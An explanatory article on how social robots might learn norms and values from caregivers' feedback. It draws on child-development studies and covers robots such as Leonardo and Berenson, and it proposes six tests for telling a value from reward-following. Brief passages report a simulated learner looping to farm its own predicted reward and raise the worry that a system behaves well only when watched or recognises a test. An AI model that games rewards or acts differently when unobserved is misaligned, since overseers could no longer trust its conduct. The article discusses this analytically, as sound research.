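# Robots acquiring social norms and values from human caregivers

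## What it would mean for a robot to acquire a value

Social robots work among people in places such as homes, hospitals and schools. Since the early 2000s, researchers have built some that learn how to behave from the people around them, so that programmers do not have to write every rule in advance. A person teaches the robot roughly as a parent teaches a toddler, by smiling, frowning, giving praise or saying "no", and the robot changes its behavior in response. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had already proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly with reward and punishment signals that make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. He wanted the teacher to give orders in a language as well, because he thought a pupil taught only through rewards and punishments could receive no more information than their number allows.

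Suppose a robot arm reaches for a cup of hot tea next to a child, a woman at the table says "no", and the robot stops. It might have learned to leave alone that particular cup, hot drinks in general, or hot drinks near children. It might have learned that this woman dislikes having her tea moved, which would not apply to other people's tea, or it might have learned only to keep its arm still while she is looking. Or it might have come to care whether the child gets hurt, in which case it would also move a knife out of the child's reach, even if nobody had ever mentioned knives. The arm stops in every case, so someone watching could not tell which of these the robot had learned.

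### Rewards, norms, preferences and values

In machine learning, a reward is a number that a learning system is built to increase over time. A reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation or action, such as plus one for delivering a cup and minus one for spilling it. Evaluative feedback is a person's praise or blame for what the learner has just done. It becomes a reward only if a programmer has software convert it into a number, for instance by turning the word "no" into minus one. These terms do not imply that the robot enjoys or minds anything.

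*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. The demand separates a norm from a widespread preference. Standing in line to order coffee is a norm, whereas taking milk in it is a common preference because nobody insists that others do the same. The paper defines values as ideals, such as loyalty or honesty, which a person can serve by many different actions.

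Schwartz (2022), a psychologist who studies values across cultures, makes much the same distinction: values apply across actions and situations, whereas norms usually refer to specific ones. He also holds that values are inseparable from feeling. Taken strictly, that would mean a machine without feelings could not have values, whatever it did. For comparing robots, it is enough to define a value more loosely as something an agent cares about across situations and can serve through many different actions. The agent shows that it cares by what it seeks, avoids and gives up. At the kitchen table, the woman's wish to keep her tea where it is would be a preference, "don't touch hot drinks at the table" could be a norm, and the child's safety would be a value.

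A robot that learns only from reward will not distinguish one person's preferences from what a community demands. The woman may say "no" because she is fussy about her cup or because any adult in the house would object, but the robot receives a reward of minus one either way. Malle, Rosen and colleagues argue that reward functions in general have this limitation unless the designer adds something further.

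Observing that many people do something does not show that they are following a norm. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, give the example of a hot day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. Their standard for complying with a norm is fairly strict. The agent must know that others follow it and demand it of each other, and must try to follow it for that reason. By this standard, they argue, a system that learns from rewards or sanctions (visible negative responses to someone who breaks a norm) learns how to behave but forms no representation of the norm. It cannot state what it has learned or notice when two norms conflict. They make an exception for some algorithms that infer explicit rules from what people do.

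### What remains when the caregiver leaves

A more practical problem with learning from approval is that the person giving it eventually leaves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied this problem in *Value Internalization*, using a simulated learner on a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. The learner lost 0.045 in reward for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. The caregiver left after 6,000 rounds, while the learner went on learning. Its visits to the green square soon fell to zero, as one would expect, since moving forward still reduced its reward and reaching the square no longer increased it.

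A second learner did better. While the caregiver was present it also trained a separate network to predict her rewards, and once she had gone it used the predictions in their place. Its total reward was

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

where R_e is the cost of moving, R_s the caregiver's reward and R_i the predicted one, and P is 1 while the caregiver is there and 0 afterwards. This learner carried on as well as one whose caregiver had never left. After training on grids with a single block it could also teach itself to cope with five, and it ended up about as good as a learner that received the caregiver's real rewards on the harder grids. But when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the prediction network on only a twelfth of the data, the learner took to moving in loops that earned it more and more of its own predicted reward, and it reached the green square less often. What it had kept was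 a copy of someone else's scoring, and whether a copy of that kind could ever amount to a value is a matter of dispute.

Developmental psychologists have long faced the same problem with children. A toddler who leaves the stove alone while his father is in the kitchen may touch it once his father leaves. Psychologists call the process by which children come to follow a rule as their own, without supervision, internalization, and they have had to find ways to distinguish it from obedience.

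Much of the best evidence comes from Grazyna Kochanska at the University of Iowa, who distinguishes two kinds of compliance. In committed compliance, the child takes up the mother's demand eagerly, as if it were the child's own idea. In situational compliance, the child cooperates half-heartedly, and only while the mother keeps up the demand. *Mother-Child Mutually Positive Affect, the Quality of Child Compliance to Requests* (1995), by Kochanska and Nazan Aksan, first related the two kinds to what children do when alone, using 103 pairs of mothers and children aged 26 to 41 months. A follow-up by Kochanska, Aksan and Koenig, *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience* (1995), found that committed compliance in toddlers predicted internalization at preschool age and that situational compliance did not.

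The fullest account is Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001). *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* followed 108 children through laboratory visits at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months, and 101 remained at the end. At each visit, the mother asked the child to clear up a large number of toys from the floor (the "do") and forbade the child to touch a shelf of very attractive toys within easy reach (the "don't"). Coders classified the child's behavior in each 30-second segment of the recordings. A child who looked at the shelf, said "no touch" and turned away unprompted showed committed compliance, while one who stopped when told but was soon hovering around the shelf again showed situational compliance. The table gives the share of segments in which each kind prevailed. Most of the others showed noncompliance.

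| Age | "Don't": committed | "Don't": situational | "Do": committed | "Do": situational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 40% | 9% | 14% | 14% |
| 22 months | 78% | 9% | 21% | 27% |
| 33 months | 90% | 4% | 21% | 31% |
| 45 months | 85% | 4% | 29% | 32% |

At the end of the visit the mother repeated the ban, gave the child a dull sorting job and went to sit behind a closed door in the next room. The child then had eight minutes alone with the shelf, except that after the first minute a woman the child did not know came in, played with three of the forbidden toys for a minute, and left. Children scored high on internalization if they looked without touching and held out for a long time before playing. At 33 and 45 months, children also did a matching trial for the "do", in which they had to go on tidying alone for five minutes. They found this much harder, and tidied eagerly for only 20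 percent of the time at 33 months and 26 percent at 45.

Children who showed committed compliance with their mothers tended to behave better when alone. Of 24 correlations between committed compliance and conduct without supervision, 12 were statistically significant and six more came close. The significant ones were moderate, between 0.21 and 0.43 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Situational compliance had no significant positive correlation with conduct alone, and two negative ones. The link with committed compliance held after Kochanska and colleagues controlled for the child's sex, how forcefully the mother used her power and, for the forbidden toys, the child's interest in them. So if two children both take their hands off a toy when told, the way each does it gives some indication of how that child will behave alone.

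The children's internalization was narrow, though. A child's committed compliance with "don't" barely predicted the same child's committed compliance with "do", and each predicted how the child behaved when alone only in its own kind of task. Committed compliance correlated only weakly (0.23 at 33 months) with willing cooperation with another adult, the experimenter. More fearful children also did better with the forbidden toys but no better with the tidying. The analysis of how children behaved when alone did not adjust for fearfulness, so some of their restraint with the toys may have been timidity.

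Other work complicates the distinction between situational and committed compliance. *From Compliance to Self-Regulation*, an analysis of data on 1,364 children, treats situational compliance as a step toward committed compliance. In a later paper, *Committed Compliance, Moral Self, and Internalization*, Kochanska proposed that children who comply willingly come to see themselves as good, and that this self-image then guides their behavior. Her data on 74 children at 56 months supported this only for boys. The meta-analysis *Parenting Behaviors That Shape Child Compliance* acknowledges that the reasons behind any one act of obedience remain hard to judge.

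An older experiment with a forbidden toy shows that the same behavior can have different motives. As the textbook chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* recounts it, an experimenter had children rate some toys, forbade them to play with one, and left the room. Some children had heard a mild threat and others a harsh one. No child played with the toy. But when the children rated the toys again, those who had heard the mild threat liked the forbidden one less than before, and clearly less than the harshly threatened children did. Freedman, in *Long-Term Behavioral Effects of Cognitive Dissonance* (1965), brought children back to such a toy several weeks later with the threat removed, and according to the textbook the change was still there. Both groups would have looked equally obedient to an observer, but the prohibition had changed what the children wanted only in the mild-threat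 group. Even there, it had changed a preference, which is some way short of a value.

### Children who correct a puppet

A child who follows a rule when alone may still do so for private reasons, such as fear or habit. Norms also involve demanding that other people follow them, and children start doing this surprisingly early. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested this with invented games and a hand puppet called Max. In one game, "daxing", an adult showed the child how to push a building block across a foam board with a wooden bat until it dropped into a gutter. She also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated that as a mistake. Max then arrived, announced that he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control version, the adult presented both actions as equally good and named neither, and Max said only that he would show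 the child something before tipping the board in the same way.

Each of the 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds did two tasks of each kind. The three-year-olds objected in the language of right and wrong ("It does not go like this!") significantly more often when Max had made a mistake in the game than when he had done the same thing outside it. The two-year-olds rarely talked that way and were more likely to give him orders, such as "Take the stick!" When orders are counted too, the two-year-olds also protested more when Max's action broke a rule.

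In a second study, the adult taught another 24 three-year-olds a more complicated version, in which a block painted half red and half blue served as a die and decided whether a player could put a piece into a hole in a wall. This time the children learned the game in every task, and Max always used the blocks for ordinary building. The tasks differed only in whether he had first said that he would dax too or that he would build instead of daxing. The children protested far more when he had said he would dax, since the rules did not bind him if he was not playing. Two-year-olds taught a simpler game showed the same pattern, and they again protested by giving orders rather than by saying how the game goes.

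This is interesting because the children had nothing obvious to gain. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) observe that a child may conform to a norm merely to please adults or avoid their sanctions, but that it is much less clear why a preschooler would scold someone else for breaking one. Perhaps children think the rule applies to everyone. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) interpret the puppet studies this way in a later review, and find that two- and three-year-olds quickly draw the same conclusion about new games.

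One reason for caution is that children who intervened more in the warm-up tasks, where Max made mistakes, also protested more later, so a silent child may have been shy rather than indifferent. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) note in *Young Children's Protest* that the method measures protest at the breach of a constitutive rule, one that defines a game, as the rules of chess make a piece of wood a queen. *Developing an Understanding of Social Norms and Games* objects more bluntly that such rules are not social norms at all, and that the studies therefore provide limited evidence about how children come to understand norms. This objection seems partly fair, since tipping a foam board hurts nobody. Still, the children held someone else to a standard and dropped it when it did not apply, which is more than obedience requires.

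### Six tests

The experiments with children suggest what to look for in a robot. Six questions help to separate holding a value from following rewards:

- Origin: did teaching change what the robot seeks or avoids?
- Absence: does the conduct last without feedback or an observer?
- Transfer: does it extend to new cases by the feature the teacher meant?
- Cost: does it hold against a task or an order?
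- Others: does the robot apply it to other agents?
- Reasons: does it revise the rule for a reason, and not just for a new signal?

An engineer could program the kitchen robot to keep away from anything above 50 degrees. The child would be safer, but the robot would fail the origin test because it would have acquired nothing from the woman at the table. The harsh threat also fails this test, since it changed the children's behavior without reducing their liking for the toy. Robots are easier to check than children because a researcher can often open the program and see whether the marks or numbers that control its behavior have changed since the lesson.

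One test of whether a robot has acquired a value is whether it still acts on that value when the caregiver is absent. Passing means little if someone has switched off the robot's learning, because it will then keep doing whatever it did last, with or without a caregiver. The test is more informative when the robot is still learning, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner was, or when it can tell whether anyone is watching. A robot that can tell might behave well only when watched. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this worry with drivers who slow down before a speed camera and speed up after it.

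To show transfer, the robot should also leave a bowl of hot soup alone but still handle iced tea in the same cup. If it only avoids the soup, it may have learned to avoid anything on the table. Transfer from one hot cup to another is enough for a norm about hot drinks, but a value has to extend to quite different kinds of action, as in the knife example. The toddlers Kochanska studied did not consistently transfer even from "don't touch" to "do tidy up", so a robot that fails at such distant transfer is failing at something young children also find difficult.

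Baum and colleagues argue that a fine for speeding is a price, which a driver in enough of a hurry may decide to pay. A norm against betraying a confidence instead removes the gain from the list of reasons, so someone negotiating a deal does not weigh the secret against the profit at all. A robot's penalty of minus one for touching the cup can work like the fine, because a bonus of plus ten for clearing the table quickly would outweigh it. Psychologists use games to test whether children follow rules under temptation. In the study *Children's Representations of Parents Account for Multifinality in Outcomes of Parental Control*, an experimenter asked children of four and a half to guess which stuffed animals lay under some scarves, without peeking, and left them alone for three minutes. They could win a prize only by breaking the rules. For a robot, the temptation can be a task it has to finish,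 or a second person who orders it to hand over the tea. The robot need not follow a norm in every case, since Baum and colleagues allow that one norm may give way to another, as when a person breaks a confidence to prevent serious harm.

The test of others, whether the robot reacts when someone else breaks the rule, comes from the case of Max. Psychologists also include it in the questionnaire they use to measure internalization. In *Kindergarten Children's Attachment Security, Inhibitory Control, and the Internalization of Rules*, mothers rated statements such as "Gets upset when a guest breaks a household rule." A robot that kept its own arm away from the tea and watched calmly while a second robot grabbed the cup would have learned something about its own behavior, but perhaps nothing more. A norm is partly a demand that people make of each other, so this test also helps show whether the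 robot took the "no" as more than one woman's preference.

The last test is the most demanding. If the woman says "yes" the next day and the robot starts to pick up hot cups, it has followed a new signal. If she tells it that the tea has gone cold, and it moves that cup but still leaves the hot ones alone, it has changed its behavior because a fact relevant to the rule has changed. The three-year-olds did something like this when they let Max build after he said he was not playing, although nobody had rewarded them for doing so.

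A robot can pass a test, fail it, or never face it because the experimenters did not set up the situation. An untested situation counts neither for nor against the robot. Passing is evidence of a value but not proof, because a programmer could write six separate routines, one per test, and produce a machine that passes them all and cares about nothing. Baum and colleagues raise the deeper problem that nobody can observe how a system behaves when it is unobserved, so a system that behaves well when it seems to be alone may have recognized the test. This suspicion does not apply to a robot that cannot detect observers, though its good behavior when alone is then less impressive. The evidence is stronger when one robot passes several tests that its designers did not have in mind. If the robot cares whether the child gets burned, that would explain all of the results, while someone who thinks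 it only follows rewards has to find a separate explanation for each.

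## Robots that learn from a person's face what to approach and avoid

A one-year-old often looks at a parent's face before touching an unfamiliar toy. The child is more likely to explore the toy if the parent looks pleased, and tends to leave it alone if the parent looks frightened. Psychologists call this social referencing, which means using another person's emotional reaction to decide how to treat something unfamiliar. Since the early 2000s, research groups in the United States and France have built robots that learn in roughly this way. The robot uses a person's reaction to assign an object a positive, negative or neutral value, called a valence, which determines whether the robot approaches or avoids the object.

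Unlike a habit, a mark of this kind can affect several kinds of behavior at once, such as where the robot looks, what it reaches for and which way it drives. It could therefore be the starting point for a value, though it might also be only a record of the faces people have made.

### Social referencing in infants

Psychologists have studied social referencing with a "visual cliff", a large sheet of Plexiglas with what looks like a four-foot drop in the middle. *Social Referencing*, by Walle, Reschke and Knothe, describes an experiment by Sorce, Emde and colleagues (1985) in which the caregiver waited on the far side and posed a fearful or positive expression. Infants reliably looked at the caregiver as they came to the edge, and whether they crossed depended on that expression.

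*Learning From and About Others* (Breazeal, Buchsbaum and colleagues, 2004) draws on the developmental literature to list the abilities an infant needs to do this. The infant has to understand the expression, and babies begin to tell faces apart at two to three months. It also has to evaluate events instead of reacting to them in a fixed way, which infants can do at around nine months. Between nine and twelve months, infants start to follow an adult's gaze or pointing finger to an object. Near the end of the first year, they also grasp that the adult's emotion is about that object specifically.

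The child often picks up a feeling about the object, not an instruction. An infant who gets a joyful message about a toy may go up to it and kiss it, and one who gets a fearful message may swat it aside, although the adult has demonstrated neither action. Psychologists call this emotional referencing and distinguish it from instrumental referencing, in which the child looks to the adult to find out what to do.

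Children usually rely on an adult's face for guidance only temporarily. I-LABS's *Social Referencing*, a teaching module from the University of Washington, gives the example of a toddler who gets a reassuring look before going down a slide. After a few successful trips, he knows he can do it and stops looking to his caregiver for guidance.

### Leonardo

Leonardo was a humanoid robot about two and a half feet tall, with an expressive face and movable ears. Cynthia Breazeal's group at the MIT Media Lab used it to study how robots could learn from people. In *An Embodied Computational Model of Social Referencing* (2005), Thomaz, Berlin and Breazeal gave it three interacting systems: emotional empathy through facial imitation, shared attention, and an affective memory that stores how the robot has appraised things.

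Empathy has a technical meaning here. In an imitation game, the robot made faces and a person copied them. Software tracked 22 points on the person's face, and a neural network learned how these points corresponded to positions of the robot's own face. The robot then copied the person's faces.

The designers had also made the robot's facial expressions affect its internal state, which consisted of variables for valence and arousal. When the robot copied a smile, its valence became positive, and it learned to associate the sight of a smile with that state. Breazeal and colleagues took the idea from experiments in which people who posed an expression began to feel the matching emotion. According to MIT Media Lab's *Leonardo*, an online description of the project, the designers also hardwired the robot to appraise soothing speech as pleasant, so tone of voice could confirm that a kind face meant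 something positive.

The robot then had to work out what the person was reacting to. This was hard because it had to look away from the toy to read the person's face. If it attached the emotion to whatever was in front of its camera, it would mark the face as frightening and learn nothing about the toy. Leonardo therefore kept track of the topic separately from what it was looking at. An object gained votes for each moment that either the robot or the person looked at it. It lost votes for each moment that it was out of focus, and more when another object was in focus. Suppose an object gains three votes per step when looked at, loses one when out of focus, and loses another when a different object is in focus. After ten steps of looking at the toy, it would have 30 votes. It would lose at most four during a two-step glance at the person's face, so it would stay the topic.

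A new object puts the robot into a state of uncertainty, which makes it look at the person's face. If the person looks afraid, for instance, the robot stores a negative valence with the object that has the most votes. This valence puts the robot into a negative state, in which it tends to avoid or reject the object. The valence stays in memory, so the robot reacts the same way when it encounters the object again, and the person doesn't need to repeat the expression.

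The evidence that this works is fairly thin. In 2004 Breazeal and colleagues described the full scenario as still under development, and showed the facial imitation on an animated version of the robot because the real one did not have its silicone face on. A year later Thomaz and colleagues reported that the robot could demonstrate social referencing similar to that of infants. A demonstration by a robot's own designers does not show how it would do with other people. Breazeal (2009), in *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, acknowledges that researchers commonly taught and evaluated the robots they had built.

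Her group did test Leonardo with outsiders on a related task. Eighteen participants taught it a secret rule about which foam blocks it could use to build a figure, such as only the red and blue ones. Leonardo watched how they moved the blocks. If someone pushed a green triangle away from the robot, it lowered its estimates of the odds that green blocks and triangular blocks were "good". It learned the rule in 33 of 36 interactions. "Good" meant only that a block was allowed in the figure, and the cue was a hand movement rather than a face. But the robot labeled colors and shapes instead of single objects, so what it learned about one green block carried over to all the others.

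### The head and the arm

Sofiane Boucenna, Philippe Gaussier and their colleagues at the University of Cergy-Pontoise in France tried to produce social referencing with a much simpler system. They used a robot arm and a robotic head with a camera and a movable face, in *Autonomous Development of Social Referencing Skills* (2010) and later in *Development of first social referencing skills* (Boucenna, Gaussier and Hafemeister, 2014). They built in a few facial expressions, each tied to an internal state, but gave the robot no examples of human expressions.

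The robot learned those in two to three minutes. It entered a random internal state and made the matching face, which a person sitting opposite copied. The robot could not see its own face, so the person in effect served as a mirror. Each time, the network picked out small patches of the camera image, such as the corner of a mouth, and strengthened their connections to the robot's current internal state. When the person later smiled without being prompted, the patches activated the state for joy, and the robot smiled back. This depends on the person's cooperation, because someone who answered every smile from the robot with a scowl would teach it to associate scowls with joy.

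The robot next learned about objects. The person presented an object and made a face at it. The face put the robot into the corresponding state, and the network connected that state to the visual features of the object. This is conditioning of the kind Pavlov used to make dogs salivate at a signal. The same learning rule served for faces and for objects:

change in weight = learning rate × feature activity × (shown emotion − predicted emotion)

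The weight is the strength of the connection between a visual feature and an emotion. The shown emotion is 1 if the person is expressing it and 0 if not. The predicted emotion is what the robot already expects when it sees the object. The robot learns more when its prediction error is larger.

Suppose an object has a single visual feature with an activity of 1, and the learning rate is 0.2, both chosen for easy arithmetic. At first the robot predicts nothing, so the first smile raises the weight for joy by 0.2 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. On the second trial the robot already predicts 0.2, so the weight increases by 0.2 × 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16. After four smiles, the person begins to look angry at the same object. The shown value for joy is now 0, so the weight for joy shrinks while the weight for anger grows.

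| Trial | Person's face | Joy, after the trial | Anger, after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | smile | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | smile | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | smile | 0.49 | 0 |
| 4 | smile | 0.59 | 0 |
| 5 | angry | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | angry | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 7 | angry | 0.30 | 0.49 |

If the robot acts on the higher of the two numbers, it switches from reaching for the object to avoiding it after the third angry face. A longer history of smiles would delay the change only slightly. Even if the person had smiled a thousand times and the weight for joy had reached 1, four angry faces would lower it to 0.41 and raise the weight for anger to 0.59. The robot in effect keeps a running average of the faces it has seen with the object, one that gives older faces less and less weight.

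Boucenna and colleagues showed this reversal with the real arm. The arm reached for an object after the person had reacted to it with a positive expression. When the person then reacted negatively to the same object, its value reversed and the arm avoided it. This demonstration, which had no group statistics, shows that the mechanism can work, but not how reliably it would work with a range of people.

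The reversal also shows how the robot differs from the toddler on the slide. The toddler finds out for himself whether the slide is safe, and what he learns can confirm or contradict his caregiver's expression. Under the robot's learning rule, only another face can change an object's value, whatever happens when the arm touches the object.

*Teaching a Robot to Read Faces* (d'Urso, Boucenna and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reports some of the missing numbers, though only for reading faces. Eighteen participants played the imitation game with a robot head called Ferdinand, which used the same learning rule. The robot recognized between 65 and 85 percent of expressions, depending on the emotion, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing among the five. When the researchers restricted its attention to the mouth after it had learned from whole faces, the average fell from about 70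 percent to about 35. Ferdinand did not learn to value objects, but these figures matter for robots that do, because every misread face would push an object's value in the wrong direction. Occasional errors would tend to average out over many trials, but a robot that regularly mistook one person's anger for something pleasant would learn to reach for whatever that person disliked.

### What the face is about

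A frown can refer to an object or place, or to what the robot has just done. The French group compared these two uses on a mobile robot in *Using Emotional Interactions for Visual Navigation Task Learning*. In one version, the experimenter judged the robot's behavior through facial expressions, and the robot gradually learned which way to move from each place to reach a goal. In the other, the robot associated an angry face with its current location and learned to avoid it. Learning places to avoid was very fast but seemed unsuitable for teaching the robot to reach somewhere. Learning from judgments of its behavior took longer, but the robot could then reach the goal from anywhere in its surroundings.

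Much other work treats a person's expression as a judgment of the robot's behavior and converts it into a reward. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes experiments by Broekens in which each expression stood for a fixed number, and a robot that received these numbers learned significantly faster than one that didn't. Such a reward makes an action more or less likely, whereas a robot that has learned an object's valence can use it to choose among actions nobody has judged. In that respect, the valences that Leonardo and the French robots learn are closer to values than rewards are.

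Social referencing does not have to involve valence. Fan, Jouaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Social Referencing Disambiguation with Robot Mental Imagery for Domestic Service Robots*, consider a household robot that is asked to pass the salt but does not know which container holds it. Their robot checks whether the person is paying attention and, if not, waves or speaks. It then uses the person's gaze, gestures and words to work out which object they mean, and remembers the answer for next time. Fan and colleagues contrast this practical purpose with the emotional associations of earlier robots. Their robot learns the name of an object, which gives it no new reason to approach that object.

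### Does the robot need to know that people have minds?

In *Development of first social referencing skills*, the French group concludes from its experiments that the robot can learn these tasks "without knowing that the other is an agent", provided that the human partner has some empathy for the robot head or at least "resonates" with it. Boucenna, Gaussier and Hafemeister (2011), in *Development of joint attention and social referencing*, extend the claim to joint attention, the ability to look where someone else is looking. On this view, the robot needs only a simple system linking sensations to movements, and that system need not be specialized for dealing with people.

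Breazeal and colleagues cite Baldwin and Moses, who argued in 1994 that social referencing shows a simple but genuine understanding of other people's minds. But a network that doesn't represent minds can apparently produce much of the same behavior. If so, the behavior alone is weak evidence of what an infant understands.

Breazeal and colleagues take the opposite view about robots. They hold that a robot must represent the person's states as distinct from its own, and that Leonardo could not do social referencing if it could not attribute emotional states to anything outside itself. The two groups partly mean different things by the term. For Boucenna and colleagues, a robot that comes to avoid what a person frowned at has done social referencing, but Breazeal's group also requires the robot to represent the frown as someone's reaction to something.

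A robot that only pairs faces with objects can be misled when a person is mistaken. Suppose a woman smiles at a box because she thinks it contains chocolate, but the robot has seen someone replace the chocolate with a mousetrap. The robot will still mark the box as good, while one that keeps track of her beliefs could discount the smile. Leonardo had some of this ability. In a separate demonstration, it helped two people while keeping track that one of them was mistaken about where objects were. People can also disagree. If a father smiles at a knife and a mother frowns at it, the French robot's learning rule blends the two reactions into one number without recording who felt what.

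The claim seems right about simple cases, although the person supplies much of the social understanding by copying the robot's faces at the right moment and reacting to one object at a time. But a robot that does not represent people cannot represent one person demanding anything of another. It could therefore learn at most a preference, not a norm, and it could not tell whose preference it was.

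### Berenson at the museum

Gaussier and the anthropologist Denis Vidal wanted to study preferences with their next robot, Berenson, named after the American art critic Bernard Berenson. It drove around the Quai Branly museum of indigenous art in Paris wearing a bowler hat. In Euronews' *Art critic robot tours Quai Branly in Paris* (2016), Vidal calls what it acquired an "artificial taste". *Artificial esthetic* (Karaouzene, Gaussier and Vidal, 2013) reports a first experiment in which museum visitors taught the robot preferences based on their own. *Readability of the gaze and expressions of a robot museum visitor* (Moualla, Karaouzene and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail how the robot worked.

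In *La formation de nos gouts esthetiques etudiee avec le robot BERENSON*, a popular account from the Ministère de la Culture, the robot attaches a positive value to a work that someone presents with a smile. Moualla and colleagues describe a different procedure. A museum mediator, a member of staff who guides visitors, asked visitors to choose a work they found more or less interesting than the others. Someone steered the robot in front of it with a joystick, and the mediator entered the visitor's opinion with a two-button mouse. The mouse replaced the facial expressions the group had used in earlier work, but the rest of the learning was the same. The weight changed in proportion to the difference between the emotion the mediator entered and the one the robot predicted.

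Once it had learned, Berenson moved around the museum on its own. When it saw a work with a positive value, it turned toward the work and made a joyful expression. It made a negative expression when it saw a work with a negative value, and headed for something else. The network also associated everything it saw with a neutral value, but 10,000 times more slowly than with a positive or negative one, so very old associations gradually faded.

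Berenson also reacted to works that nobody had taught it about. It compared small patches of the camera image with patches it had stored, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. During teaching, it stored a patch as new unless it matched an old one at 0.98 or higher. When the robot was moving on its own, a match of 0.78 was enough to recognize a patch. So if part of an unfamiliar mask looked roughly like part of a mask that a visitor had liked, the robot treated the new mask as liked too. Some visitors' faces resembled the works closely enough to get a value this way.

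Each recognized patch of an object counted as a vote on the object's value, which at first gave detailed objects too much weight. A disliked object with five recognizable patches would have outweighed a liked one with three, and the robot would have headed for the disliked one. Moualla and colleagues therefore divided the votes by the number of patches and made the positive and negative values compete. In a test with 1,300 images of 13 objects, the robot recognized the object in 870. It located 80 percent of those to within 30 pixels, compared with 69 percent before the change.

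The researchers also surveyed visitors to find out whether they could tell what the robot was doing. Seventeen had heard an explanation of how it worked and 20 had not, and they answered on a five-point scale from "never" to "always". The two groups gave similar ratings for whether Berenson's behavior seemed coherent (3.6 with the explanation, 3.5 without) and whether what it saw guided it (3.7 and 3.4). But the informed group averaged 3.7 on whether they had understood what it was doing, while the uninformed group averaged 2.4, a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Moualla and colleagues conclude from the similar ratings that uninformed visitors could more or less read the behavior. That interpretation is generous, because a survey of only 37 people can easily miss a real difference, and people can find a robot's behavior coherent without knowing its goal.

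In a later, more direct test, visitors to another exhibition at the museum received a map of 28 works that the robot had learned about and marked which ones it seemed to like or dislike. They were right in 46 of 60 cases for the works they mentioned often, but in only 12 of 21 for those they rarely mentioned, little better than chance. The researchers attribute most of the mistakes to the robot, which confused works that looked alike. It recognized unusual-looking works better and went to them more often, so visitors had more chances to see how it reacted.

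Berenson's preferences also depended on where it had learned them. In *Is it useful for a robot to visit a museum?* (2018), Moualla, Boucenna and colleagues trained one population of simulated robots on recordings of museum visitors' reactions to artworks and another on laboratory objects. In a new environment, the museum-trained robots varied more in their preferences than the laboratory-trained ones. The researchers think this diversity could help a group of robots in unfamiliar places, since one of them might make an accidental discovery. Such variety is harmless in matters of taste, but it would be less welcome if the robots were learning which objects are dangerous to a child.

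### Results on the six tests

All three robots pass the origin test, though the evidence for Leonardo and the arm comes from demonstrations. Engineers built in the tendency to approach anything with a positive mark, but people determined which objects got one. Berenson also kept acting on its marks after the visitors who taught it had left. It passes the absence test only weakly, because it could not tell whether anyone was watching and had nothing to gain by changing its behavior. The other two robots also stored their marks, but nobody tested how long the marks would last.

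Berenson is the only one of the three robots whose designers tried to extend its learned valences to new objects, and it mostly fails the transfer test. It went by visual resemblance, while a visitor might have liked a mask for its workmanship or because it was funny. The arm fails the test of reasons, since it began to avoid an object merely because someone made a different face at it. Berenson learned by the same rule, so pressing the other button would presumably have reversed its response, but neither it nor Leonardo was tested this way. The tests of cost and of others were not run on any of the robots, since none had to give anything up to act on a learned valence or saw another agent handle something it had learned to avoid.

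## Deechee, the robot that learned to say "no"

Parents say "no" to forbid things, and it is among many children's first ten words. It is an awkward word for a robot to learn because robots usually learn words by linking them to what their sensors detect, which researchers call symbol grounding. This works for the names of objects, colors and actions, but a camera can't see anything that looks like "no". In his doctoral thesis, *Robots that Say 'No'* (Foerster, 2013), Frank Förster of the University of Hertfordshire in England observed that the earliest forms of negation seem to depend on what the speaker feels or wants. A robot might therefore be able to link the word to an emotional state.

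Förster and his colleagues tested this idea in two experiments with a child-like robot called Deechee. In the second experiment, people forbade the robot to touch certain boxes and pushed its arm away when it reached for them, much as the mothers in Kochanska's studies put a shelf of toys off limits. The researchers wanted to find out how children learn to say "no", not to make the robot obedient, but their records are detailed enough to show how much of a prohibition reached the robot.

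### Where a child's first "no" comes from

In a 1957 book, the psychoanalyst René Spitz argued that children learn the word "no" when their parents forbid things. *Robots Learning to Say “No”* (Förster, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) summarizes his account. A toddler reaches for something, the parent says "no", and the toddler is kept from finishing the action. The toddler gets frustrated and comes to associate that feeling with the word. Later the child identifies with the parent, reverses the roles, and uses the same word to refuse things. The summary leaves open whether the toddler is interrupted by the word itself, a hand on the arm, or the disappearance of the object, a difference that turned out to matter a great deal in the experiments.

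Roy Pea suggested another source in 1980, building on earlier work by Joanna Ryan. Parents often put into words what a child seems to feel or want. If a baby turns away from a spoonful of fish, her father may say "No, you don't like fish." Pea and Ryan called such remarks intent interpretations. When the feeling is negative, the remark often contains a negative word, so the child hears "no" when she is unwilling. She only has to notice that the word and the feeling go together, and does not have to put herself in her father's place.

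Both accounts could be true, since a child hears "no" in both situations. But in Spitz's account the word starts out as a demand that someone else makes of the child, while in Pea's it starts out describing the child's own preference.

### Five boxes and a list of likes

Deechee was an iCub, a humanoid robot built to resemble a small child. It sat at a table opposite a participant, with five cardboard boxes between them. Each box had a shape printed on its sides, such as a heart or a square, and the participant's task was to teach the robot the names of the shapes.

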